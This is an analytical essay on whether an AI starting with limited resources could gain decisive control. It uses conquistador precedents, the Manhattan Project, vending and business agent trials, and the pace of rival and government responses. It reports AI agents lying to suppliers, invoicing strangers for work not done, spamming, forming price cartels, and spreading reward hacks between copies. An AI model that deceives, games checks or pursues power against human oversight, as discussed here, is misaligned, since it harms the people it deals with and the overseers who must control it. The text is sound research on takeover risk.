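The evidence so far suggests that owners often achieve less with their resources than they expect. But a few conquerors achieved far more than their resources made likely, which matters for an AI that starts with few resources.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, argues against the common view that a newly built AI would have almost nothing, and so could take over only with technology or intelligence so extreme that it outweighed everybody else combined. Paul Christiano's calculation about the team that starts with a billion dollars fits that view. The Afonso in the title is Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander.

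| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, much larger than the Aztec | States and ports around the Indian Ocean |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Time taken | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 for full control | 1506–1513, by Kokotajlo's dating |
| Plan beforehand | A goal, and rumours of a rich empire | A goal, and Cortés's example | A scheme agreed with the king |

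Cortés improvised the most. He landed in April 1519 with 13 horses and a few cannons, defying his superiors and knowing very little about the country. He made allies along the way, entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, and took the emperor hostage to rule through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took the city.

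Pizarro reached the Inca Empire during a civil war and a devastating epidemic. He promised to come in peace, but ambushed and captured the emperor at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. He later killed the emperor, allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet rulers. One of these rulers escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his own followers became discouraged.

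Afonso had something much closer to a detailed plan, in which Portugal would seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade and keep everyone else out. His opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did. He failed to capture Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, and Portugal never shut its rivals out of the Red Sea. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in writing that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513.

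Kokotajlo's talk on the same cases, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than the other claimants. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all its opponents at once.

An expedition of 500 that doubles in size with every success has more than 100,000 people after eight successes. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and any failure is fatal, the chance of getting that far is about 17%. If each has a 95% chance, it rises to about 66%. A moderate advantage in skill can therefore make a large difference to how far a conqueror gets. So can the ability to survive a defeat, as Cortés did when the city of Tlaxcala took him in.

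### Allies, disease and practice

Native allies made up at least 98% of Cortés's army at the final siege. They gave him roughly as many warriors as the Aztecs, whose strength Kokotajlo puts between 80,000 and 300,000. His 1,000 Spaniards alone would have been outnumbered at least eighty to one, and their equipment was not good enough to make up for that. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

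Cortés is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else, but a poor one to the claim that a conqueror's side must be about as strong as its opponents by the end.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk cited Matthew Restall's history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that the native peoples were never a single side. They were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The rulers of Tlaxcala may have seen the Spaniards as a useful resource in a war against the Aztecs. They misjudged what would happen afterwards, when the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the region.

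Other readers, some citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, thought Kokotajlo had greatly underrated disease. In Mexico, smallpox broke out after Cortés took the emperor hostage, and it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo accepts that it caused chaos the Spaniards could exploit and later stopped native populations from recovering, but he thinks it had fairly little to do with the fall of Tenochtitlan. His argument is less convincing for Peru, where an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and so helped to start the civil war. Disease did not help Afonso, but he tried only to hold ports, not to rule the empires behind them.

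The conquerors had also practised. Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, Hispaniola, Puerto Rico and Cuba before Cortés sailed, and Cortés had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. Pizarro had spent decades in the Americas and made two earlier voyages down the Pacific coast, on which he found signs of a rich empire but conquered nothing. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for about a century.

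Cortés and Pizarro received few men from home, and Cortés's largest early reinforcement was a force that had come to arrest him. But other support from home was hard to replace. Their horses, steel and gunpowder came from Europe or the Spanish Caribbean, and Kokotajlo suggests that they may have obtained their first audiences only because they claimed to speak for a powerful king.

Kokotajlo's thought experiment helps separate equipment from skill. In it, Cortés gives all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trains them thoroughly and goes home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked experience of arriving among strangers, judging which outrages people would tolerate, and turning one faction against another.

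If that is right, the conquistadors are an odd precedent for an AI that gathers general-purpose resources first, because they gathered hardly any. They brought specialised skills in warfare and diplomacy to divided opponents and improvised, so their conquests are better evidence for improvising than for accumulating resources. Cortés didn't need local knowledge in advance either, since he acquired it as he went, partly through two interpreters: a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya, and Malintzin, a woman who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language.

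Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might substitute for the conquistadors' experience, since no AI would have practised taking over the world. This is uncertain. General intelligence plus everything people have written about diplomacy could well be better preparation than twenty years in the Caribbean. But it could also leave out the lessons Pizarro learned from his two disappointing voyages, which he was able to survive and try again.

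Both American conquests also relied on institutions that others had built. Pizarro could give orders to an empire because its people were used to obeying one man. Afterwards the Spaniards worked through local elites and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. An AI that several governments already depend on might likewise take over working institutions instead of building its own, but it could not obtain them all by capturing a single ruler.

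Another participant in the discussion asked why nobody had conquered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Part of the answer was that empires become harder to hold together as distances and language differences grow. One commenter had found that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, within a factor of two. The Mongols reached about 110 million and split within a generation. This limit on size may not apply to an AI, because computers would remove the delay in sending messages and copies of an AI might stay more loyal to one another than Mongol princes did.

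### Two billion dollars for a bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, is the best test of whether money can buy a decisive weapon. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project employed some 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. By Mearsheimer's figures, the United States spent roughly $306 billion on the war, so the project accounted for well under 1% of the total. Adjusted for inflation, it cost roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than the shipping company's AI manages.

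Nobody could have built an atomic bomb in 1935, however much they spent, because nuclear fission was still unknown. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might be small enough for an aircraft to carry. By the time large-scale funding began, physicists had a good idea of what to build and why it should work.

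When the Manhattan Project began, several methods of making fissile material looked possible but none had worked on an industrial scale, so the project's leaders paid for several at once. They dropped one early, and eventually built plants for three ways of enriching uranium as well as reactors that made plutonium. In July 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos found that its intended design for a plutonium bomb would not work and reorganised around another.

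The project's leaders therefore improvised a good deal and used money in place of foresight, just as defenders of accumulation envision. But they were choosing from a short list of methods that experts in the field had drawn up. Paying for every method protected them against being wrong about the engineering, but not against being wrong about the physics on which all the methods relied. If there had been a 20% chance that no bomb was possible, no number of plants could have raised the chance of success above 80%.

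Money was also less important than it looks. The government took over land, moved its residents, and gave the project priority for scarce materials. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the electrical equipment. Many of the scientists had fled fascism in Europe and had strong reasons to help. A private buyer with $2 billion would have had none of these advantages. An AI with $40 billion would have to get them from a government, or do without them while hiding a workforce the size of a city.

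Other weapons programmes of the same war had worse results. Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission, never achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. It spent heavily on the V-2 ballistic missile, which was a great technical success but made no difference to who won. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only until 1949, and nuclear weapons have since mostly kept their owners from conquering one another.

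### The expeditions that failed

People remember successful conquests and forget most of the failed ones, just as they remember the atomic bomb and forget most of the programmes that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who came to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 to attempt a conquest of his own. He marched inland with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico.

Hernando de Soto had helped Pizarro seize the Inca emperor, and from 1539 he led more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. He seized local chiefs as Pizarro had seized the emperor, but none of them controlled an empire. De Soto died during the expedition, and about half of his men survived. Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, died in 1553 fighting the Mapuche of Chile, who kept their independence for centuries.

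These men had much the same weapons and training as the successful conquerors, and two of them had learned directly from Pizarro. But the people they fought had no central ruler, so there was nobody to take hostage who could command everyone else.

When a listener asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. He reasonably answers the charge of choosing only successes by noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He also predicted, from Cortés and Pizarro alone, that there would be a third case from the same period, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. But a search for successful conquerors will miss failed ones such as Narváez.

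Calculating a proper base rate would require a list of every attempt by a small outside force to take control of a much larger society, including the failures. The list would also need to record the size of each force, its allies, its experience, any epidemic, how united the defenders were, and how long control lasted. Nobody appears to have compiled such a list. The three famous successes would mean a 50% success rate if there had been six attempts, but only 5% if there had been sixty. The figures from Lindley and Schildkraut are the nearest substitute, but they cover states in large wars rather than small expeditions like that of Cortés, who set out with fewer people than a modern battalion.

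For an AI, the list would also have to separate attempts that began with specialised skill from those that began with money and a general ability to learn. The East India Company, which came to Bengal to trade and ended up governing it, might be a better comparison than Cortés. No one has ever controlled the whole world, and the people who came closest to trying, such as Napoleon and Hitler, already had the army and treasury of a great power.

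## What AI agents have achieved with money, computing power and copies

Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents money and told them to make more. These trials resemble the shipping company's situation more than any war does, though the sums are tiny and most trials are short.

Anthropic ran one of the first such tests in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. For about a month in 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop, where it could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money, and employees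 talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop.

A second phase went better. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business opened in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the improvement to newer models and better tools, but adds that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it still ran into legal trouble. People made many of the adjustments, having watched the first shop fail and kept changing the system. Adding a second agent did not bring the same improvement at a newspaper's office, where, according to Futurism, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended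 in financial ruin.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models can run a shop many times under similar conditions. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, pays $2 a day for the site, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

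In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, finishing with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and used $104 worth of computing per run, compared with Astra's $810. Low scores go out of date quickly. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, while Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. Newer models do not always do better, though, since Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

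The best models all kept working at a steady rate throughout the year and bought their stock cheaply, either by negotiating or by looking for better suppliers. Their success therefore came mostly from persistence and frequent adjustment, helped by general knowledge of how retail works, rather than from a plan fixed at the start of the year.

Some of the bargaining was fraudulent. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less for each item than it really had. In another run, a supplier matched a price that Opus had invented. A real wholesaler might call the competitor, or tell other wholesalers about the lie, so an agent that bargains this way might earn less outside the simulation.

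The evidence comparing agents with humans is weak. The site Aigazine describes a chart from the original Vending-Bench in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking finished above a line for human performance, but a single line is little evidence of what an experienced shopkeeper could do. The simulation also limits what an agent can do with money. Each agent has only one machine, so its score can't show whether it could have turned $15,000 into a chain of shops.

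### Real customers

Agents have done much worse at starting businesses in the real world. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made nothing. When its providers blocked it for sending too many emails, Qwen 3.8 switched to invoicing strangers for work it had not done, billing them more than $12,000 in total. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them until one complained publicly. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial.

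The agents had $2,100 between them and spent about $360 on real transactions, so lack of money was not what stopped them. The computing needed to run them cost around $2,800.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested three newer models with more money and stricter rules. Each model started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 apiece. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and could create additional agents. The models could not contact potential customers uninvited and had to deliver within a day. All fifteen businesses lost money. GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, a Ukrainian report on the trial, gives the results for each model.

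| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that had left its money in the bank would have beaten all three, so the ranking is weak evidence of business skill. Andon Labs also warns that five businesses per model are too few to separate skill from luck. The contest had no human entrants, and most people would probably also fail to make a new company profitable in 77 hours.

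Claude's record shows the limits of quick adjustment. It made 315 changes to its businesses, around 63 each, including price tests, but made only 11 sales, about two per business. Visits to its websites would have given it some information, but with so few sales, an agent is mostly guessing which change worked.

Practical problems also mattered. Microsoft blocked Claude's advertising account because Claude lacked the documents to verify its identity. Gemini advertised video greetings from Santa with guaranteed delivery within 24 hours before it had hired an actor. The models still delivered all twelve orders that customers paid for, so they could supply a product once they had a buyer. But the fifteen businesses together spent only about a quarter of their $15,000, and in three days the models did not find a way to use the rest to get the customers they lacked.

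### Rivals who answer back

The Arena version of Vending-Bench puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there, 27% less than when it worked alone. Grok 4.7's average fell by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. Sol still won three of the four games, so it kept its advantage under competition despite earning less.

Some agents tried to avoid competing. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A forecast of a rival's behavior can therefore become outdated when the rival's developer releases a new version.

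Strategy games are an older test of the same ability. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. It made a new plan each turn, but it had learned from tens of thousands of earlier human games, and the rules never changed. An AI seeking control of the world would have no comparable set of past attempts to learn from.

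In *AI as Strategist*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's moves in a series of strategic crisis scenarios. The trials suggest that AI strategists would trade dozens of moves a day and constantly probe for an advantage, and that even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn towards conflict. The evidence, which Mazarr calls anecdotal, is consistent with improvisation, but moving fast did not reliably get either side the outcome it wanted.

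Forecasting tests measure prediction separately from action. On ForecastBench, where models and people estimate the probabilities of real events, the best language models had overtaken the general public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed. ForecastBench still does not test the hardest part of a contest, which is dealing with events that change in response to what the forecaster does.

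The rival vending businesses were competing for customers and the suppliers were part of the simulation, so none of them was trying to shut the agent down. An agent that threatened a government would face people who wanted to find and stop it.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

AI agents have used computing power and copies to achieve far more impressive results in mathematics. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several hard questions, including all the open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Four days later, the agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

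OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

- Different groups received different versions of the question. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result.
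- The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used another AI tool to collect each group's best insights and passed these on to the others.
- A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the first agents had started. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

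This is the best example so far of gathering a general resource first and choosing its use later. The researchers did not know in advance which problem the agents would solve, but the agents could work on any of them, so the whole effort could shift to one question after an early success. Willison estimates that the output of all the agents, including those on other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work accounted for about $6.5 million of that. The shipping company's AI could pay for thousands of such runs if enough hardware were available to rent.

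However, people made the important decisions about where to direct the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI also began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on closely related questions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to follow an approach it learned about from their work. OpenAI answers that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour gave it a reason to try when it did.

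### A program rewritten for $120,000

GitHub used AI agents to move the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), the engineer Stephen Toub writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises Toub's accounts and reports that the project took about $120,000 in AI costs and three weeks of Toub's own time, spread over three and a half months, for more than 800,000 lines of code. Toub thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

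GitHub's engineers replaced Copilot's runtime one component at a time and kept releasing the product throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate sets of changes, with automated tests and human review. The engineers could therefore catch a mistake in one component before the next ones depended on it.

The old program also served as a detailed description of what the new one should do. The rewrite of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with more than 22 million downloads a month by its own count, had the same advantage. Dozens of agents translated about 535,000 lines of it in 11 days. Bun's tests were written in a different language from the code being translated, so the same tests could check the new version (Willison 2026). Engineer's Codex notes that designing a new product is harder to automate, because no test can show whether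 a feature should exist.

### Do cheap checks explain the difference?

These cases suggest that resources turn into results most readily when the agent can check its work cheaply and try again. Suppose each attempt costs $a$, each check costs $c$, and a share $p$ of attempts succeeds. If the check never makes a mistake, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{a+c}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs $50 and one in a thousand succeeds, a success costs an average of $51,000 when checking whether each attempt worked costs $1, and about $1.05 million when checking costs $1,000. An agent may therefore be able to afford 999 failures for each success if checking is cheap.

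The check must also be hard to fool. If it wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures, then the share of accepted results that are really successes is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If an attempt's chance of success, $p$, is one in a thousand and the check wrongly passes 1% of failures, only about 9% of accepted results are good. If the check wrongly passes one failure in a million, 99.9% of accepted results are good. Running ten times as many copies produces ten times as many good and bad results, so the share of good ones stays the same. Making an enormous number of attempts is useful with the proof checker Lean because a false proof has almost no chance of passing.

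One programmer's project comes close to a direct test of the explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how Maurice Heumann used a team of agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game. The agents' first month of code was easy to read but wrong, because they had invented some of the logic and left other parts out. A reviewing agent failed to stop them because it had no objective standard and was influenced by the comments they wrote to justify their changes. Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original game byte by byte. The agents tried to cheat it at first, but 83% of the functions now match exactly. The results improved greatly once there was a reliable check, while the task and the kind of labour stayed much the same.

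Judgements of quality are harder to automate. Hundreds or thousands of agents at the company Cursor produced a web browser with more than a million lines of code, some of them running for about a week without a break. It could display real web pages, though with many bugs and with the help of existing components. In Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, a maintainer of one of those components calls the code "a tangle of spaghetti" that could never support a real browser engine. The agents could easily check that the code ran, which did not tell them whether anyone could build on it. Similarly, when Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

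The businesses don't fit this explanation neatly, because a bank balance is as easy to check as a proof. But the balance changes some time after the decisions that affect it, and it doesn't show which decision was responsible. Trying again after a failure is also harder in business than with a proof, because a failure can annoy potential customers. After Grok's spam and Qwen's invoices, some of them would not open another message.

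Robots provide stronger evidence against the explanation. A November 2026 benchmark gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid, clear scores, and five practice runs on each of ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they put away five dishes in 90 trials with a dishwasher. Success at these chores was easy to judge, but the models lacked the ability to grasp things, which people seldom learn from text.

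This points to a rival explanation, that agents succeed where people have already written down most of the necessary knowledge. The two explanations are hard to separate, because work in mathematics and software is easy to check and both fields have vast written records. But five practice runs are very few compared with the attempts of 10,000 agents, and the way the models control the robot may be part of the problem. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

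Easy checking isn't enough in mathematics either. OpenAI's agents could have checked a proof of any of the other Millennium problems in the same way, but the September run solved only Navier–Stokes. Moving the agents to that problem cut short their work on the others, so this is weak evidence that they couldn't have solved them. The run still shows why an agent benefits from having many possible targets. OpenAI needed one success and did not care much which, whereas an AI that needs a particular general's loyalty can't switch to another target.

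### When one copy cheats

Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that identical copies can behave very differently depending on what they have seen other agents do. Despite the success of 10,000 agents, copies may therefore not be interchangeable, and an AI may not be able to multiply its labour just by starting more of them.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running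 the same model.

When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated, but 94% did when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Copies that seem reliable when tested one at a time may therefore be unreliable as a team.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 dishonest programs, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. This may be partly because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record.

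Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time.

Cheating spread less when honest agents in the networks posted warnings: it stood at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater, two warnings reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 2. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid studied only programming problems with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen in a working company.

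These results make the estimated value of the copies of the shipping company's AI less certain. The earlier calculation treated the correlation between the copies' errors as fixed, but in Vaid's experiments it rose sharply when the agents could read one another's work. OpenAI's groups of agents also shared their best ideas, and a bad idea could have spread to every group in the same way. Lean would have rejected a false proof, but no program can test a claim by a copy in a port office that it has an official's support. If the claim is false and other copies see headquarters accept it, they may start sending similar reports.

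The AI could keep its copies apart, but then they could not build on each other's discoveries. It could compromise by replacing them often. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference: the cheating rate was 39% with exposure and 32% without. But a fresh copy working in a ministry would know its minister only from its predecessor's notes.

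## How rivals respond, and whether the result is sudden or gradual

A decisive advantage is relative, so the shipping company's AI has to outgrow everyone who would resist it. Its success depends on how its resources compare with theirs after they have noticed it and reacted, perhaps by working together.

### Eleven years or three

Suppose an agent holds a share $s$ of the world's resources. Its holdings grow by a factor of $g$ each year, and everyone else's grow by a factor of $h$. The number of years it needs to reach half of the total is

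$$t=\frac{\ln\frac{1-s}{s}}{\ln\frac{g}{h}}.$$

An agent that starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and doubles them yearly, while the rest of the world grows by 5%, reaches half in about 11 years. If the ratio of its resources to everyone else's rises tenfold each year instead, it takes about three years. The shipping company's AI starts with $40 billion, which is 0.008% of the world's wealth if the total is around $500 trillion. At the same growth rates as the first agent and its rivals, it would reach half in almost 15 years.

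Other people would see little of this growth until late. In the 11-year case, the agent's share is 2.4% after five years, 15% after eight and 39% after ten. Growing from 5% to half would take about four and a half years if governments left the agent alone, and 22 years if they stepped in at 5% and cut its growth to 20% a year through taxes and restrictions. But if the ratio of its share to everyone else's were rising tenfold a year, it would go from 5% to half in about 15 months, and governments would have only that long to agree on restrictions and enforce them.

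Half is just a convenient marker, because not everyone would resist. If a quarter of the rest of the world resisted and the others stayed neutral, an agent with 20% would match its opponents. This brings the date forward by only about two years in the 11-year case, but by about ten years for an agent growing by 20% a year. Dividing the opposition therefore helps slow-growing agents most. Cortés, for example, depended on native allies and had almost nothing of his own that could grow.

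The early growth also needs more explanation than the late growth. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources has to double about 17 times, relative to everyone else, to match them. An account that starts when only three doublings remain leaves out about the first 14.

### Is it better to sell or to hoard?

How fast a project grows relative to its rivals depends on whether they can share in its discoveries. Kokotajlo and Christiano argued about this online in 2019. Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies trading with and learning from one another. Kokotajlo accepted that picture but argued that a single project might still win. He thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910, so a lead of about 30 years would have been enough at that pace of progress. If progress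 became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough.

One reader objected that an army from 1939 would soon have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. The reader also noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with roughly a 30-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat.

Kokotajlo's argument rests on a simple model in which each project can use public discoveries and its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 10 discoveries a year and five rivals make 8 each. The rivals together make four times as many as the leader, but if every project keeps its discoveries secret, the leader's advantage over each rival grows by two a year, reaching 30 discoveries to 24 after three years.

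If the rivals trade with one another, each can use 40 new discoveries a year. The leader then stays ahead only if it obtains more than 30 of those 40 while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo thought this was possible, because a coalition covering much of the world would contain many people willing to leak or sell secrets, whereas one company can guard its own fairly well. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. Stolen secrets may also take years to exploit. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did.

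Christiano doubted that secrecy is usually worth the loss of trade. Companies let others use their technology because they get paid for it, and they spend the money developing more. A project that refuses to sell has less to spend on chips and research. Christiano argued that if a project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo replied that the project would attract attention long before then, and somebody would tax, nationalise or copy it.

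A project that hoards its advances needs a patient funder. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had been losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company had gone on paying. But in a very fast-growing economy, a funder that is rich this year may be relatively poor in three years. If a project that sells its advances doubles its $10 billion annual budget every year, it will be spending $80 billion a year after three years, while a hoarder with a steady budget will still be spending $10 billion. Kokotajlo granted some of this and suggested that a government could tax the whole growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. They still disagreed mostly about whether a company could do it. Kokotajlo later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake.

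Another participant suggested a middle course, in which a project sells the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies now earn most of their money this way. The shipping company's AI similarly sells transport and advice but keeps its methods secret. Kokotajlo's reply applies equally to this case, because a large and successful business is easy to notice.

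### An export order and a three-month lag

In 2026 a government reacted to an AI company that was pulling ahead. On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's two most advanced models under export controls (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). According to Lawfare, nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. In theory the order let US citizens keep using the models, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that it amounted to a complete ban, because Anthropic could not quickly separate citizens from everyone else and some of its own staff are foreign nationals.

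About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary let a list of trusted partners use one of the models again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Both models returned on 1 July. In the meantime, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to customers the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Center for American Progress calls the outcome an emerging system of de facto licensing.

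The government did this by sending Anthropic a letter, which the company obeyed. It did not need better AI than Anthropic's. A court or ministry could similarly block access to much of what an AI could accumulate, including bank accounts and leased data centres. But Anthropic is a well-known company that is easy to locate, and its models' abilities were public knowledge two months before the order. An AI working through several companies in a dozen countries would be harder to stop with one letter. Observers also disagree about the government's motives. Some blame an unapproved deal with a South Korean telecommunications company, and others an older quarrel over military use, so the episode is weak evidence that governments would recognise an attempt to gain control.

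The other half of Kokotajlo's reply is copying, which has been quick. A rough measure of its speed is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* found an average lag of three months on its general index, but in October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

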